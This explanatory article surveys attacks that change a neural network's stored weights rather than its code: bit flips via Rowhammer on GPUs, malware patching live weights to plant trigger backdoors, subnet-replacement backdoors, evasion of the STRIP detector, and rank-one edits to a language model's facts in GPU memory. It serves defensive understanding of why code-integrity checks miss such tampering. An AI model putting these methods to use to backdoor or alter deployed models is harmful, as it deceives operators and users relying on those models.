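# Attacks on neural networks that change stored values instead of program code

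## What code-integrity checks cover, and what they leave out

A neural network is a program that multiplies its inputs by a large set of learned numbers, called weights or parameters, and passes the results through further layers of the same arithmetic. The weights are stored in ordinary computer memory as data, so someone who changes them can change what the network does without changing the program's instructions. Researchers call this a bit-flip attack when it inverts selected bits of the stored values.

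Most of a computer's protections cover the program rather than its stored values. Code integrity is the assurance that a machine runs only code that somebody approved. On servers, laptops and phones, much of that assurance comes from code signing, secure boot, non-executable memory and control-flow integrity. Whether a change to a stored number can get past one of these mechanisms depends on what it checks and when.

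### Four checks on code

Code signing lets a recipient check where a program came from and whether anyone tampered with it on the way, but not whether the code is any good. A developer hands a finished program to a signer, who computes a digital signature with a secret key, and the recipient's computer checks that signature with the matching public key. Cooper, Feldman and Witte (2018) write in *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing*, a bulletin of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that a valid signature proves that nobody has modified the code and identifies who controlled it at the time of signing.

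Code-integrity checks usually run as code is loaded into memory. Windows validates a driver or system file each time it loads one, according to Microsoft's *Code Integrity*. According to Apple's *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS*, all executable code on iPhones and related devices must be signed with an Apple-issued certificate, and the system also validates the libraries an app links against when the app launches. Apple's *SecCodeMapMemory(_:_:)* describes a function that has the operating system's kernel use the signature to validate individual pages (fixed-size blocks of memory) as it reads them from disk.

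Secure boot uses signatures to check the software that runs before and beneath applications. As a machine starts, it computes a digest (a short fingerprint) of the firmware, bootloader, operating system and kernel drivers in turn, and compares each digest with a list of acceptable values. Microsoft's *Secure Boot* explains that anything untrusted does not load. Secure boot ends with startup, and the operating system does all the later checking, so it must itself be genuine. Some designs also protect the checked code after startup. Apple's *Operating system integrity* describes a memory controller that denies writes to the region holding kernel code once startup is complete, and a further layer that keeps application code from changing after its signature check, even if an attacker has compromised the kernel.

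An attacker might still send machine code disguised as data, for example in a message that overflows the space reserved for it, and then trick the program into running it. Non-executable memory blocks this. The operating system marks data pages as non-executable, and an attempt to run an instruction from one raises an exception that normally ends the program. Microsoft's *Data Execution Prevention* lists the stack and the default heap, where programs keep their working data, among the protected areas. The check applies whenever the processor fetches an instruction and doesn't limit which values a data page may hold.

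A more sophisticated attack adds no foreign code. A program stores in memory some of the addresses it will jump to, such as the place to resume after a function ends. An attacker who overwrites one can make the program run its own approved instructions in an order that nobody designed. *Control-Flow Integrity* (Abadi, Budiu and colleagues, 2005) introduced control-flow integrity (CFI), a run-time check that a program jumps only to places its design allows. An analysis first produces a graph of all permitted jumps. Jumps with a fixed destination need no run-time check. For jumps whose destination is computed as the program runs, a rewriting tool puts a label at every permitted destination and adds a short test just before the jump to check that the destination has the expected label.

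One example is a sorting routine that receives the address of a comparison function, which may be "less than" on one call and "greater than" on the next. Both functions carry the same label, which the program checks before calling them. If an attacker replaces the address with that of an unrelated system function, the label does not match and the program stops. If the attacker instead swaps "less than" for "greater than", the label matches and the program sorts the list in reverse order. The check also does not cover the numbers in the list.

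Abadi and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 16%, and 45% at worst, on the hardware of the time. This overhead has since fallen. *Control Flow Integrity*, part of the documentation for the widely used C and C++ compiler Clang, lists an overhead below 1% for one kind of check in the Chromium browser. By default, the program aborts as soon as a check fails.

The attacker that Abadi and colleagues assumed matters more for neural networks. They designed control-flow integrity (CFI) so that an attacker with full control over a program's data memory could never make it execute any instruction outside the permitted control-flow graph. This is a strong guarantee about jumps, but it doesn't stop the attacker from changing the data. They acknowledged that CFI doesn't stop exploits that stay inside the graph, and they excluded hardware faults that might alter what an instruction does.

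Security researchers call a stored value non-control data if it influences what a program does but is not an address the program jumps to. Cheng, Liljestrand and colleagues (2019), in *Exploitation Techniques and Defenses for Data-Oriented Attacks*, define a data-oriented attack as one that changes such values without violating control-flow integrity. Researchers had demonstrated these attacks on server programs by 2005. Chong (2025), in *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses*, attributes the continued lack of full protection to slowdowns, incompatibility with existing software and hardware, and defences that each stop only one or two kinds of attack. One scheme for complete memory safety slows programs by 116% on average.

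### The same code with different numbers

A neural network has little code relative to its data. The code repeats a few simple steps, which are to fetch a weight, multiply and add. The same approved code can recognise dogs or tumours, depending on which weights it loads.

A textbook filter for horizontal edges, of the kind found in the first layer of an image classifier, has nine weights in a square. The top row is −1, −2, −1, the middle row is all zeros, and the bottom row is 1, 2, 1. The program lays the square over nine pixels, multiplies each pixel's brightness by the weight above it, and adds the results. The sum is 0 on a uniformly bright patch, where every pixel is 1, and 4 on a patch that is dark (0) above and bright (1) below, which indicates an edge. Changing the 2 in the bottom row to −2 makes the same program return −4 for the uniform patch and 0 for the edge.

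Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, show the same thing in a real classifier, where changing one sign in an early edge filter drastically alters the picture it passes to later layers. But when they flipped randomly chosen sign bits across 48 image classifiers, even 100,000 flips did not consistently reduce accuracy for many of the designs. Most weights matter little on their own, so an attacker who can change only a few has to choose which ones.

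None of the four checks catches the altered filter. The program's signature was valid at load time, and the program file has not changed. Secure boot finished long before the filter was altered. Non-executable memory does not block the attack because the processor never tries to execute a weight. The multiplication loop still makes the same jumps, so it passes CFI. A provider can also sign the weights file, but checking that signature at load time does not protect against later changes in memory. *BitHydra* (2025) describes how bit flips can corrupt the operating system's in-memory copy of the weights, so a program that loads the model afterwards receives the tampered version while the file on disk stays intact.

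The weights of a deployed network should stay constant until the operator replaces them, unlike ordinary data such as a web server's visitor records, which change with every request. A defender could therefore protect weights much as systems protect code, by marking them read-only or periodically comparing them with a known good copy. The four mechanisms do not do this on their own. The runtime state, meaning everything held in memory while a model runs, also includes adapters (small sets of extra weights), prompts, caches and settings. These are harder to protect this way because some of them change legitimately all the time.

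Even code has had weaker protection on graphics processors (GPUs), where most large networks run. A GPU's main memory commonly holds both a program's instructions and its global variables (*GPU-Fuzz*, 2026). Guo, Zhang and Yang (2024), in *GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit*, found that the NVIDIA GPUs of the time did not distinguish code pages from data pages, so programs could execute data and overwrite code. CFI in its original form requires that programs can do neither, so it would not have given the same guarantee on such a GPU as on an ordinary processor. A year later, Roels, Jacobs and Volckaert (2025), in *CUDA, Woulda, Shoulda*, still concluded that GPUs urgently needed robust protection.

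### What one flipped bit does to a stored number

How far a flipped bit moves a weight depends on the format of the number and on the position of the bit. Floating-point formats work like scientific notation in base two. One bit holds the sign, a group of bits holds an exponent, and the rest hold a fraction. In the 16-bit format, with five exponent bits and ten fraction bits, the value of an ordinary number is

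(−1)^s × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m / 2^10)

where s is the sign bit, e the exponent field and m the fraction field, both read as whole numbers. The number 0.75 equals 1.5 × 2^(−1), so its exponent field is 14, or 01110 in binary. Flip the top bit and the field becomes 11110, which is 30. The stored value is now 1.5 × 2^15, or 49,152. That bit is worth 16 in the exponent, so the flip multiplies the number by 2^16, or 65,536, and it does so for any ordinary value between −1 and 1 other than zero. Trained weights are mostly small fractions, which puts them in exactly this range. A single term of that size in a sum swamps all the others.

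The 32-bit format has eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits, and subtracts 127 from the exponent field where the 16-bit format subtracts 15. In the 32-bit format, 1.5 has an exponent field of 127, or 01111111. Flipping the top bit gives 11111111, which the standard reserves for infinity and for "not a number", the marker for an undefined result. Because the fraction part of 1.5 is not zero, the result is "not a number". In *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack*, Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2026) mistakenly give the result of this flip as about 3.1 × 10^38 in a background example. A defender can easily test for "not a number" because it carries through every later sum and multiplication that includes it, but such a test may miss an enormous finite value.

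Many deployed networks store their weights as 8-bit integers to save memory and time. Each integer is between −128 and 127, and the program multiplies it by a shared scale. With a scale of 0.01, the integer 5 (00000101 in binary) represents a weight of 0.05. The top bit counts as −128, so flipping it changes the integer to −128 + 5 = −123 and the weight to −1.23.

| Format | Stored value | Bit flipped | New value |
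|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating point | 0.75 | sign | −0.75 |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.75 | top exponent bit | 49,152 |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.75 | lowest fraction bit | about 0.7505 |
| 32-bit floating point | 1.5 | top exponent bit | not a number |
| 32-bit floating point | 1.5 | lowest fraction bit | about 1.5000001 |
| 8-bit integer, scale 0.01 | 0.05 | top bit | −1.23 |
| 8-bit integer, scale 0.01 | 0.05 | lowest bit | 0.04 |

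Flipping the lowest bit barely matters in any of these formats. Integers limit the harm from flipping the highest bit, because one flip can move a weight by at most 128 steps of its scale (here 1.28), far less than a factor of 65,536. An attacker on an integer network therefore tends to need to choose bits more carefully or flip more of them.

### Rowhammer and error-correcting memory

Changing a stored value normally requires permission to write to it. Rowhammer is the exception that made bit flips a concern for security researchers. DRAM, the common type of memory chip, stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks away, so the hardware refreshes every row many times a second. If a program accesses one row often enough between two refreshes, the disturbance drains charge from cells in neighbouring rows and flips some of their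 bits. The number of accesses needed has fallen over the years, from about 139,000 for DDR3 memory to 10,000 for the later DDR4 and 4,800 for LPDDR4, a low-power type, according to figures cited in *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025). An attacker cannot choose bits freely, because the location of the weak cells and the direction in which each one flips depend on the individual device (*Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, 2026). The attacker has to find weak cells first and then get the victim's data placed on them. Memory makers have added a countermeasure that refreshes the neighbours of heavily used rows early, but researchers have found ways past it on several generations of chips.

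Error-correcting code (ECC) stores extra bits that let memory hardware repair or report a small number of flipped bits. It can reduce speed and memory capacity on GPUs, so some operators leave it off. Enough flips in one place can also exceed what it can repair.

Marking the weights read-only does not stop Rowhammer, because the processor applies that mark to write instructions and the attack issues none to the victim's row. Weak cells are sparse, however, which limits the attack and affects how to interpret the experiments. Many researchers simulate faults by using their own software to change a bit, without showing that an attacker could flip it in hardware. These simulations are good evidence of what a network does after a flip, but much weaker evidence that anyone could have caused that flip on a given machine.

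### Three levels of attacker

Attacks on stored values differ most in what the attacker must already control.

An attacker inside the process can write to the memory of the program that runs the network. Attackers usually gain this access through a programming error such as a buffer overflow, but a hostile component loaded into the same program would also provide it. CFI is designed on the assumption that the attacker has this access. Guo and colleagues exploited memory errors on a GPU to overwrite a network's weights and, in the most severe cases, reduced its accuracy to the level of random guessing.

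An attacker who controls the host can change a process's memory from outside the process. Galil and colleagues list several routes: a rootkit (malicious software with the privileges of the operating system's kernel), compromised firmware in a disk controller or GPU, or a peripheral with direct memory access, which reads and writes memory without involving the processor. Code signing and secure boot are partly meant to keep this attacker out, but once the attacker is in, changing a weight is an ordinary write to a data page. Even the protections that Apple designed to survive a compromised kernel cover code and the tables that govern memory access, but not weights.

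A co-tenant only runs ordinary programs on hardware shared with the victim, as cloud customers may do. *ObfusBFA* (2025) says bit-flip attacks conventionally assume an unprivileged user on the same physical machine who can use Rowhammer to flip bits in the victim's data or code. In *GPUHammer*, Lin and colleagues assume a user who shares a GPU with the victim in alternating time slices, with ECC switched off. This last condition can occur in practice because large cloud providers let customers disable ECC on the GPUs they rent.

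*GPUBreach* (2026) uses Rowhammer to escalate a co-tenant's privileges. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *GPU Rowhammer Attack Enables Privilege Escalation and Full System Compromise*, an unprivileged GPU program corrupts the tables that manage GPU memory, gains the ability to read and write that memory at will, and can then take over the host through flaws in the NVIDIA driver. A defence may therefore fail if it assumes that a co-tenant can only cause a few scattered bit flips.

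What an attacker knows is separate from what they control. Most earlier attacks on integer networks required the architecture, the exact weights and some test data, according to *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*. Lin, Zheng and colleagues argue that this requirement is easy to meet when a model's weights are published, since anyone can download a copy and search it for sensitive bits. It is harder to meet for a private model. An attacker inside the process or in control of the host can often read the weights from memory before changing them. A co-tenant usually cannot, which gives the model some protection because most random bit flips are harmless.

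## Server programs attacked through their data, 2005

In the early 2000s, an attacker who found a memory error in a server usually exploited it by overwriting an address that the program would later jump to. Most defences of the time guarded those addresses. Researchers knew that changing other data could also work, and an example had appeared in print before the Morris worm of 1988, but they generally believed such attacks were rare against real software. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2005) tested that belief in *Non-Control-Data Attacks Are Realistic Threats*. They suspected that attackers had had no reason to try other methods. Overwriting a jump address takes little knowledge of the program, and the same malicious code then works almost anywhere.

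Some of the evidence from Chen and colleagues came from hardware faults. Members of the group had found in earlier experiments that a single flipped bit could make a server accept a false login or let malicious packets through a firewall. Another team had heated a PC's memory chips with a spotlight bulb and used the resulting errors to break the safety rules of the Java language. Chen and colleagues treated these results only as a warning, because attackers at the time usually had no way to cause hardware faults in a target machine, though Rowhammer later made this possible. In 2005 software bugs were more practical, since several common kinds let a remote user write a chosen value to a chosen place in memory.

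### Five servers and four kinds of data

To find realistic targets, the group reviewed 126 security advisories that CERT, a US centre for reporting software flaws, issued between 2000 and 2004. These covered 87 memory-corruption flaws, 73 of them in programs that serve remote users. The group then picked open-source servers with well-documented flaws of different types. Each attacker starts as an ordinary remote client who has studied the server's source code.

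| Server | Kind of data | Value changed | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WU-FTPD (file transfer) | user identity | stored ID number of the logged-in user | read and write access to any file, then a root login |
| Null HTTPD (web) | configuration | directory of programs that visitors may run | any command, run as root |
| NetKit Telnetd (remote login) | configuration | name of the program that checks logins | a root command shell |
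| GHTTPD (web) | user input | pointer to the requested address | a root command shell |
| SSH server (encrypted remote login) | decision-making | flag recording whether the user has logged in | a root session without a password |

The file-transfer server WU-FTPD needed the privileges of root, the account with full control of a Unix system, for one step of each transfer. After that step, it switched back to the user's ID number, which it had stored in memory. The group logged in as an ordinary user and exploited a flaw to change the stored number to 0, which is root's number. At the next transfer, the server switched to the altered number and so kept root privileges. The attacker could then download the system's list of accounts, add an entry with root privileges and upload the list again.

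The two configuration attacks were simpler. Null HTTPD let visitors run only the programs in one directory. Overwriting four characters of that directory's stored name changed it to the directory that holds the system's command shell. In Telnetd, the attack replaced the name of the login program with the name of a shell.

The GHTTPD attack exploited the time between a check and the use of the checked value. The server rejected any web address containing "/..", because that sequence could let a visitor reach files outside the permitted directory. It then logged the request using a routine with a buffer overflow vulnerability. The attack sent a harmless address that passed the check, then used the overflow to change the server's pointer to a second, unchecked address.

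Each data attack gained as much as an attack on jump addresses would have through the same flaw. Both kinds obtain only the server's privileges, so attacking a web server running under a restricted account would not have given the attacker root access. But the data attacks were harder to build. The group failed to build one against the mail server Sendmail because they knew less about how it worked. They also had to discard most of the values they considered, because the flaw occurred either before the program stored the value or after it last used it.

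### The login flag, line by line

The SSH attack changes one variable, called "authenticated". In simplified form, the server's login routine works like this:

```
1  authenticated = 0
2  while authenticated is 0:
3      read the next packet from the client
4      if it contains the correct password:
5          authenticated = 1
6      if authenticated is not 0: leave the loop
7  open a session for the user
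```

The flaw is in the routine that line 3 calls. An extremely large packet makes the routine miscalculate a size and write outside its buffer. Chen and colleagues used this to overwrite the flag while attempting to log in as root.

| Line | What happens in the attack | Why control-flow integrity (CFI) accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The server sets the flag to 0. | There is no jump. |
| 2 | The flag is 0, so the server enters the loop. | Both possible destinations are fixed in the code, so there is nothing to check. |
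| 3 | The packet-reading routine overwrites the flag with a non-zero value. | The call has a fixed destination, and the return address is intact, so the routine returns to the right place. |
| 4 | The password is wrong, so the server skips line 5. | The password check returns normally, and both branches are fixed. |
| 6 | The flag is not 0, so the server leaves the loop. | Every successful login leaves the loop here. |
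| 7 | The server opens a root session. | The call has a fixed destination, the same as in an honest login. |

Every jump is legal, but an honest user could not produce this sequence of jumps. In this routine, a server that skips line 5 should repeat the loop. CFI misses the contradiction because it tests each jump separately and does not check whether the program should have taken that branch. A monitor that recorded the whole path might detect it. The WU-FTPD attack would be harder to detect this way, because the file-transfer routine runs the same instructions in the same order for the attacker as for anyone else, and only the number passed to one of them differs.

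The group did not test the attack against CFI, which Abadi and colleagues published a few months later, but the outcome follows from how CFI's check works. The demonstration had one gap, because the group's malicious packet had an incorrect checksum and they altered the server to accept it. They noted that a public attack on the same flaw already calculated the checksum correctly.

They also proposed a small repair, setting the flag back to 0 just after line 3, which would erase the attacker's value before line 6 could use it. A similar change would have stopped the WU-FTPD attack. Repairs like these shorten the time during which a value is both important and exposed, but a programmer has to find each such value first.

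### From one changed value to arbitrary computation

In 2015, Carlini, Barresi and colleagues examined in *Control-Flow Bending* how much the tightest possible list of permitted jumps would help. Their ideal form of CFI permits a jump only if the program makes it in some normal run. Nobody knows how to build this, so they checked by hand that every jump in their attacks also occurs in normal use.

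In a technique called control-flow bending, the attacker can write anything to the program's data at one moment. The attacker can even replace a jump address, provided that the new address is also on the list of permitted destinations. Swapping "less than" for "greater than" in a sorting routine is a very small example.

Carlini and colleagues examined six programs: the web servers nginx and Apache, the file-sharing client smbclient, the network analyser Wireshark, the PDF viewer Xpdf and the MySQL database client. Powerful attacks remained possible in all of them except Apache, where control-flow integrity (CFI) made the known flaw useless because the attacker never gained control of memory. The results for Xpdf and MySQL are weaker because the researchers could not reproduce the public exploits and instead assumed that the attacker could write to memory.

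Adding a shadow stack took away the attacker's ability to run arbitrary code in nginx, Xpdf and MySQL. A shadow stack is a protected second copy of the return addresses, which lets a function return only to the functions that are waiting for it.

Carlini and colleagues also proved that a single call to printf, the standard C function for formatting text, can perform any computation if the attacker controls its arguments. It can do this because one of its options writes the number of characters printed so far into memory. This attack is fairly easy to block, since Microsoft's compiler disables the option by default and Linux programs can be built to restrict it.

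In *Data-Oriented Programming* (2016), Hu, Shinde and colleagues showed that attackers do not need a special function like printf. Suppose a loop in a server reads a message and adds its length to a running total, using pointers to find both numbers. An attacker who can overwrite those pointers on every pass can make the same line of code add any two numbers in memory. Other lines in the loop may copy a value or follow a pointer. By sending one malicious message per pass, the attacker can combine these operations into a program of their own without changing the server's instructions or causing an illegal jump.

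Hu and colleagues searched nine programs and found 7,518 such operations, along with 5,052 loops that might link them. An attacker can't use many of these, because a given flaw reaches only part of a program. The group confirmed that known flaws could reach 1,273 of the operations. Eight of the nine programs contained everything needed to simulate arbitrary computation. For two of them, the file-transfer server ProFTPD and Wireshark, the group confirmed that an attacker could link the operations to do this. Such an attack is Turing-complete, meaning it could in principle run any algorithm inside the victim's memory.

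Hu and colleagues then built three complete attacks on ProFTPD, all of which worked with non-executable memory and randomised memory addresses switched on. One followed a chain of pointers to the server's private encryption key and sent the key to the attacker. Another turned the server into a bot that obeyed remote commands, after more than 700 exchanges to set it up. The third changed the server's code by using the part of the system that loads program libraries, which briefly lifts write protection while it adjusts code in memory. Control-flow integrity (CFI) relies on code being unwritable, so an attack that started by changing only data could undermine it.

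Linking the operations took a lot of manual work in 2016. Chong describes a 2018 tool that automates this step but regards the existing tools as prototypes with limited functions.

### Checking which instruction wrote a value

*Securing software by enforcing data-flow integrity* (Castro, Costa and Harris, 2006) was the most direct reply to Chen and colleagues. It proposed a check on data that resembles CFI's check on jumps. For each value the program reads, a compiler lists the instructions that may legitimately have written it. As the program runs, it keeps a table of the last instruction to write to each memory location. Before reading a value, it checks the table and stops if the instruction recorded there is not on the compiler's list. Extra tests before writes keep an attacker from altering the table.

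In the SSH routine, the program reads the flag at lines 2 and 6, and only lines 1 and 5 may write it. During the attack, the packet-reading routine writes the flag last, so the check fails at line 6, before the server opens a session.

The compiler cannot always determine which instructions might write a value, so it adds any uncertain ones to the list. As a result, the check never stops a program that is working correctly, but it can miss attacks. For example, the analysis treats all the fields of a record as one object, so an overflow from one field into the next may go unnoticed. In tests by Castro and colleagues, the check stopped the SSH and Null HTTPD attacks, as well as two attacks on return addresses in other real programs and all 18 attacks in a synthetic benchmark.

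The full check slowed nine processor-heavy benchmark programs by 104% on average. A lighter version, which covers only jump addresses and some local variables, slowed them by 43% and still detected the SSH attack. The table added about 50% to memory use because it needs two bytes for every four bytes of data. A web server slowed less, with response time rising by 0.1% under light load and throughput falling by up to 23% under heavy load.

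Data-flow integrity would not detect a Rowhammer flip, because the table would still show the legitimate last writer.

Later researchers have tried to make this kind of protection cheaper, usually by checking less. Chong reviews several attempts:

- Write integrity testing checks writes but not reads, and slows programs by 7% on average. It sorts all objects into at most 256 groups, which may be too few for a very large program.
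- A hardware design that marks each piece of memory as sensitive or ordinary costs less than 2%, but it needs new hardware and cannot detect one sensitive value overwriting another.
- A 2023 version of data-flow integrity covers only the data most closely linked to memory attacks. Its overhead is 9.53%, but it may miss many attacks.

Some defences encrypt data, so an attacker without the key can overwrite a value but cannot choose what the program will read after decrypting it. The fast versions use simple masks, and an attacker who sees the masked form of a known value can work out the key. Strong encryption is so slow that it can cover only a few values, which programmers have to mark by hand.

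### Read-only data, and why weights are an easier case

In 2006, Castro and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet observed non-control-data attacks outside research. But Microsoft's *Introducing Kernel Data Protection* (2020) reports that attackers had loaded properly signed but flawed drivers and used them to tamper with the data in which Windows stores its security policy. Here too, changing data disabled a code-integrity check, which let the attackers install an unsigned driver.

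Microsoft responded with Kernel Data Protection, which makes such data read-only in a way that the operating system cannot undo. Ordinary read-only marks are in tables that the kernel controls, so an attacker with kernel privileges can remove them. Kernel Data Protection uses a second set of tables controlled by the hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating system. The processor checks both sets on every memory access. If the kernel tries to write to a protected page, the hypervisor raises an exception, which typically crashes the system.

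A driver can protect a section of its own data after setting it up, or ask for a block of protected memory that it can fill only once. Windows uses this protection for its code-signing policy, which it reads or generates at startup. Security software also no longer has to re-check the protected values periodically. The 2020 design locked the physical memory but not the translation from a program's address to that memory, so an attacker might redirect the address to a different page. Microsoft checked for this only from time to time.

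This approach suits only values that never change, because the hypervisor blocks legitimate writes along with malicious ones. Microsoft lets drivers request protected memory that they can modify later, but warns that this reduces security. The SSH flag could not be read-only, because line 5 has to change it whenever somebody logs in. The directory name in Null HTTPD could be read-only, because the server sets it at startup and then only reads it. Chen and colleagues had already suggested read-only memory for configuration data of this kind.

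A neural network's weights stay constant during inference, when the trained network is used to produce answers, so they are much more like the directory name than the login flag. Microsoft's feature doesn't cover weights in GPU memory, because it protects data belonging to the Windows kernel and its drivers, but the same principle applies to them.

Weights are easier to protect than most program data, partly because data that doesn't change is easier to check. The login flag can validly be 0 or 1, and only the program's history shows which is correct at a given moment. Each weight has a single correct value, so comparing it with a good copy can reveal even a change caused by Rowhammer.

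## Software that rewrites a deployed model

A program with administrator privileges can write to the memory of other programs. In *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Costales, Mao and colleagues (2020) used this access to plant backdoors in running networks. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

### Patching a network as it runs

Costales and colleagues assumed an attacker who can run code as administrator on the victim's machine and who knows the network's design and exact weights. They thought an attacker could easily meet the second condition for a mass-market product by getting a copy and extracting the weights. The attacker's malware finds the weights in memory and overwrites some of them. The group wrote scripts that did this on Windows and Linux to programs built with TensorFlow, a common machine-learning framework, rather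 than simulating the fault.

The attacker works out the new values in advance. The group copied part of the training data, added the trigger to the copies and relabelled them with the answer the attacker wants. They then retrained only a small selection of weights on the mixed data. The patch has to be small because sending a whole new model to the victim's machine (184 megabytes for their largest network) could alert a network monitor.

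The attacks targeted four networks. One decides whether a PDF file is malicious, one reads handwritten digits, one sorts small photographs into the ten classes of the standard CIFAR-10 test set, and one steers a car from pictures of the road. The trigger for PDFs was a pair of harmless file properties, and the trigger for images was a small pattern of pixels near a corner. The table gives the smaller successful patches for each network. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's chosen result.

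| Task | Weights in the network | Weights changed | Clean accuracy, before and after | Attack success rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious PDFs | 107,400 | 10 | 96.54%, 95.50% | 54.07%, 93.02% |
| Handwritten digits | 3,273,504 | 200 | 99.24%, 98.39% | 8.93%, 98.85% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 45,879,482 | 1,000 | 95.01%, 92.15% | 9.89%, 92.79% |
| Steering | 2,115,422 | about 100 | 98.05%, 98.62% | 33.16%, 99.73% |

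The success rates start above zero because the unmodified networks already gave the chosen answer for some triggered inputs. The PDF classifier did so for more than half of them, so the attack achieved less than the 93% figure suggests. The steering test also used a loose standard, counting any angle within 30 degrees of the target as a success. The steering network's accuracy on clean inputs rose because the downloaded version was not fully trained and improved with the extra training.

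The strongest case is the photograph classifier, where the patch changed 0.002% of the weights, about four kilobytes of data, and lowered clean accuracy by less than three points. An attacker also needs little training data. With 1% of the data and larger patches, the attack still met the researchers' own standard for effectiveness on three of the four networks and narrowly missed it on the PDF classifier.

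Costales and colleagues also defeated STRIP, a defence that looks for backdoors while a network is in use. STRIP blends each input with random images and checks how much the network's predictions vary. Blending makes a clean image hard to recognise, so the predictions vary, but a trigger tends to force the same prediction every time. Costales and colleagues trained a patch for the digit reader that made predictions for triggered images vary about as much as those for clean ones. With this patch, accuracy on clean images was 97.36% and the attack's success rate was 95.16%.

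A hash of the model file (a digest like the ones compared in secure boot) would have matched, because the malware never touches the file. The network's program would also have passed a code-signing check, because its file was unchanged too. Code signing could have stopped the malware itself on a machine that blocks all unapproved programs, but on many servers an administrator can run any program. The Windows version also loaded a library into the victim's process, so a rule admitting only signed libraries might have blocked that library. The Linux version wrote to the process's memory from outside and added no code to the process. CFI would have detected nothing in the network's program, as with the altered edge filter.

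Costales and colleagues expected read-only memory to block the write, except briefly while the program loads its weights. But they noted that an attacker running code inside the process could make the memory writable again. Protection that the operating system cannot undo, such as Microsoft's Kernel Data Protection, would be stronger.

### A backdoor that fits any copy of a design

Such a patch fits only one set of weights, so the attacker may have to compute a new patch if the model is updated. *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack without this limitation. The attacker needs only to know the architecture and have a small number of unlabelled images similar to the network's usual inputs.

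In subnet replacement, the attacker first trains a tiny network, often just one channel wide, whose output is close to 0 for ordinary images and large, say 20, when the trigger is present. The attacker then overwrites any equally narrow path through the victim's network with this tiny one, sets its links to the neighbouring channels to zero, and connects its output to the score of the chosen class. The path adds almost nothing to that score on an ordinary image but adds 20 on a triggered one, which is enough to raise it above the score of every other class. The rest of the network keeps working because large networks have more channels than they need.

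Qi and colleagues measured this by changing weights with their own scripts, and the success rate was above 99% on all seven networks in their main tests. The loss of clean accuracy depended on the network's width. For VGG-16, a wide classifier, the median loss was 0.24 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 1.28 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. For MobileNet-V2, a small network designed for phones, the median losses were 9.37 and 13.56 points, which an owner might well notice. The trigger also worked when it was printed on an object, such as a T-shirt or a notebook, and shown to a camera.

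Qi and colleagues then tested three ways of delivering the change on real systems. The simplest is to overwrite part of the model file. A hash check would catch this, but they remarked that deep-learning practitioners seldom take even that check seriously. The second leaves the file unchanged and uses malicious code to intercept the program's request to open it and supply an altered version. This worked on both Windows and Linux. The third exploits a known flaw in an image-handling library to gain remote access, then intercepts the request in the same way.

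A separate tool that hashes the file on disk does not detect interception. The program could detect the change if it hashed the exact bytes it was about to use. Reading the file once to check it and again to load it would not be safe, because the attacker could supply the genuine file the first time and the altered one the second. The web server GHTTPD had the same weakness in 2005, when it checked one address and then used another. Interception adds foreign code to the process, so a rule that admits only signed libraries could stop it. CFI would probably accept calls into a library that the system had loaded in the usual way.

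Qi and colleagues also expected antivirus software to ignore changes to model files, but did not test this. They tested several methods of finding backdoors in a finished model, and many failed to detect the attack, although STRIP could detect the simplest triggers.

### Changing one association in a language model

Both attacks make a network give a fixed answer when its input contains a trigger. An attacker may instead want to change one fact in a language model and leave everything else alone. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method for this, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), as a tool for studying how models store knowledge.

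ROME treats one weight matrix, W, as a lookup table. The matrix receives a list of numbers k, called the key, which represents a subject such as a person or a building. It returns Wk, called the value, which later layers use to produce a fact about that subject. The editor first searches for a value v that would make the model give the new answer, and then changes the matrix so that k leads to v. The simplest such change is

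W′ = W + (v − Wk)k^T / (k^T k)

where k^T is k written as a row. The added part has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk), which is v. For an input at right angles to k, the added part gives zero and the output stays as it was.

If W is the identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged, and k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), then v − Wk = (−1, 1) and k^T k = 1.

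```
W = | 1  0 |    (v − Wk)k^T = | −1  0 |    W′ = | 0  0 |
    | 0  1 |                  |  1  0 |         | 1  1 |
```

The new matrix sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), as intended, and still sends (0, 1) to (0, 1). But it sends (1, 1) to (0, 2), where the original returned (1, 1), because that input partly overlaps with k. Keys in a real model also overlap, so ROME replaces the row k^T in the formula with (C^(−1)k)^T and divides by k^T C^(−1) k, where C summarises the keys that the layer usually receives. This keeps changes to the outputs for common keys small.

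The method edits one fact at a time and in one direction. For example, changing the model's answer about Seattle's iconic landmark does not change its answers about the Space Needle. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied the method to Mamba, a language model with a different architecture from GPT's.

A rank-one edit is easy to describe, but in a real model it alters nearly every number in a matrix that may hold millions, because k and v have thousands of entries and few exact zeros. Software with ordinary write access can make such an edit, but an attacker who can flip only a few bits cannot.

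In October 2026, Stojaczyk and Tinoco demonstrated such an edit in GPU memory in *Hands Off*. They work for Stealthium, which sells a detector for this kind of tampering and so has a commercial interest in the threat. They used the same command twice to ask a small language model, which could answer only a handful of questions, the same question. Before the second run, they switched on a malicious Python library that edited the weights as the program prepared the model to answer, and the second answer had a different meaning. The edit was a real write to GPU memory, but a model this small gives little idea of how many side effects the same attack would have in a large one.

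The saved model on disk did not change, so its hash would have matched. Security tools on the host usually watch for programs that open files, start other programs or use the network. The edit did none of these and only added a little arithmetic on the GPU. Code signing, where a server uses it at all, would typically have checked the Python interpreter, which was genuine, but not the library that the interpreter read. Control-flow integrity (CFI) checks would have accepted the interpreter's jumps. The weak point of the attack is the library, because an operator who compares every package with an approved hash would notice a substitute, unless the approved version was malicious from the start.

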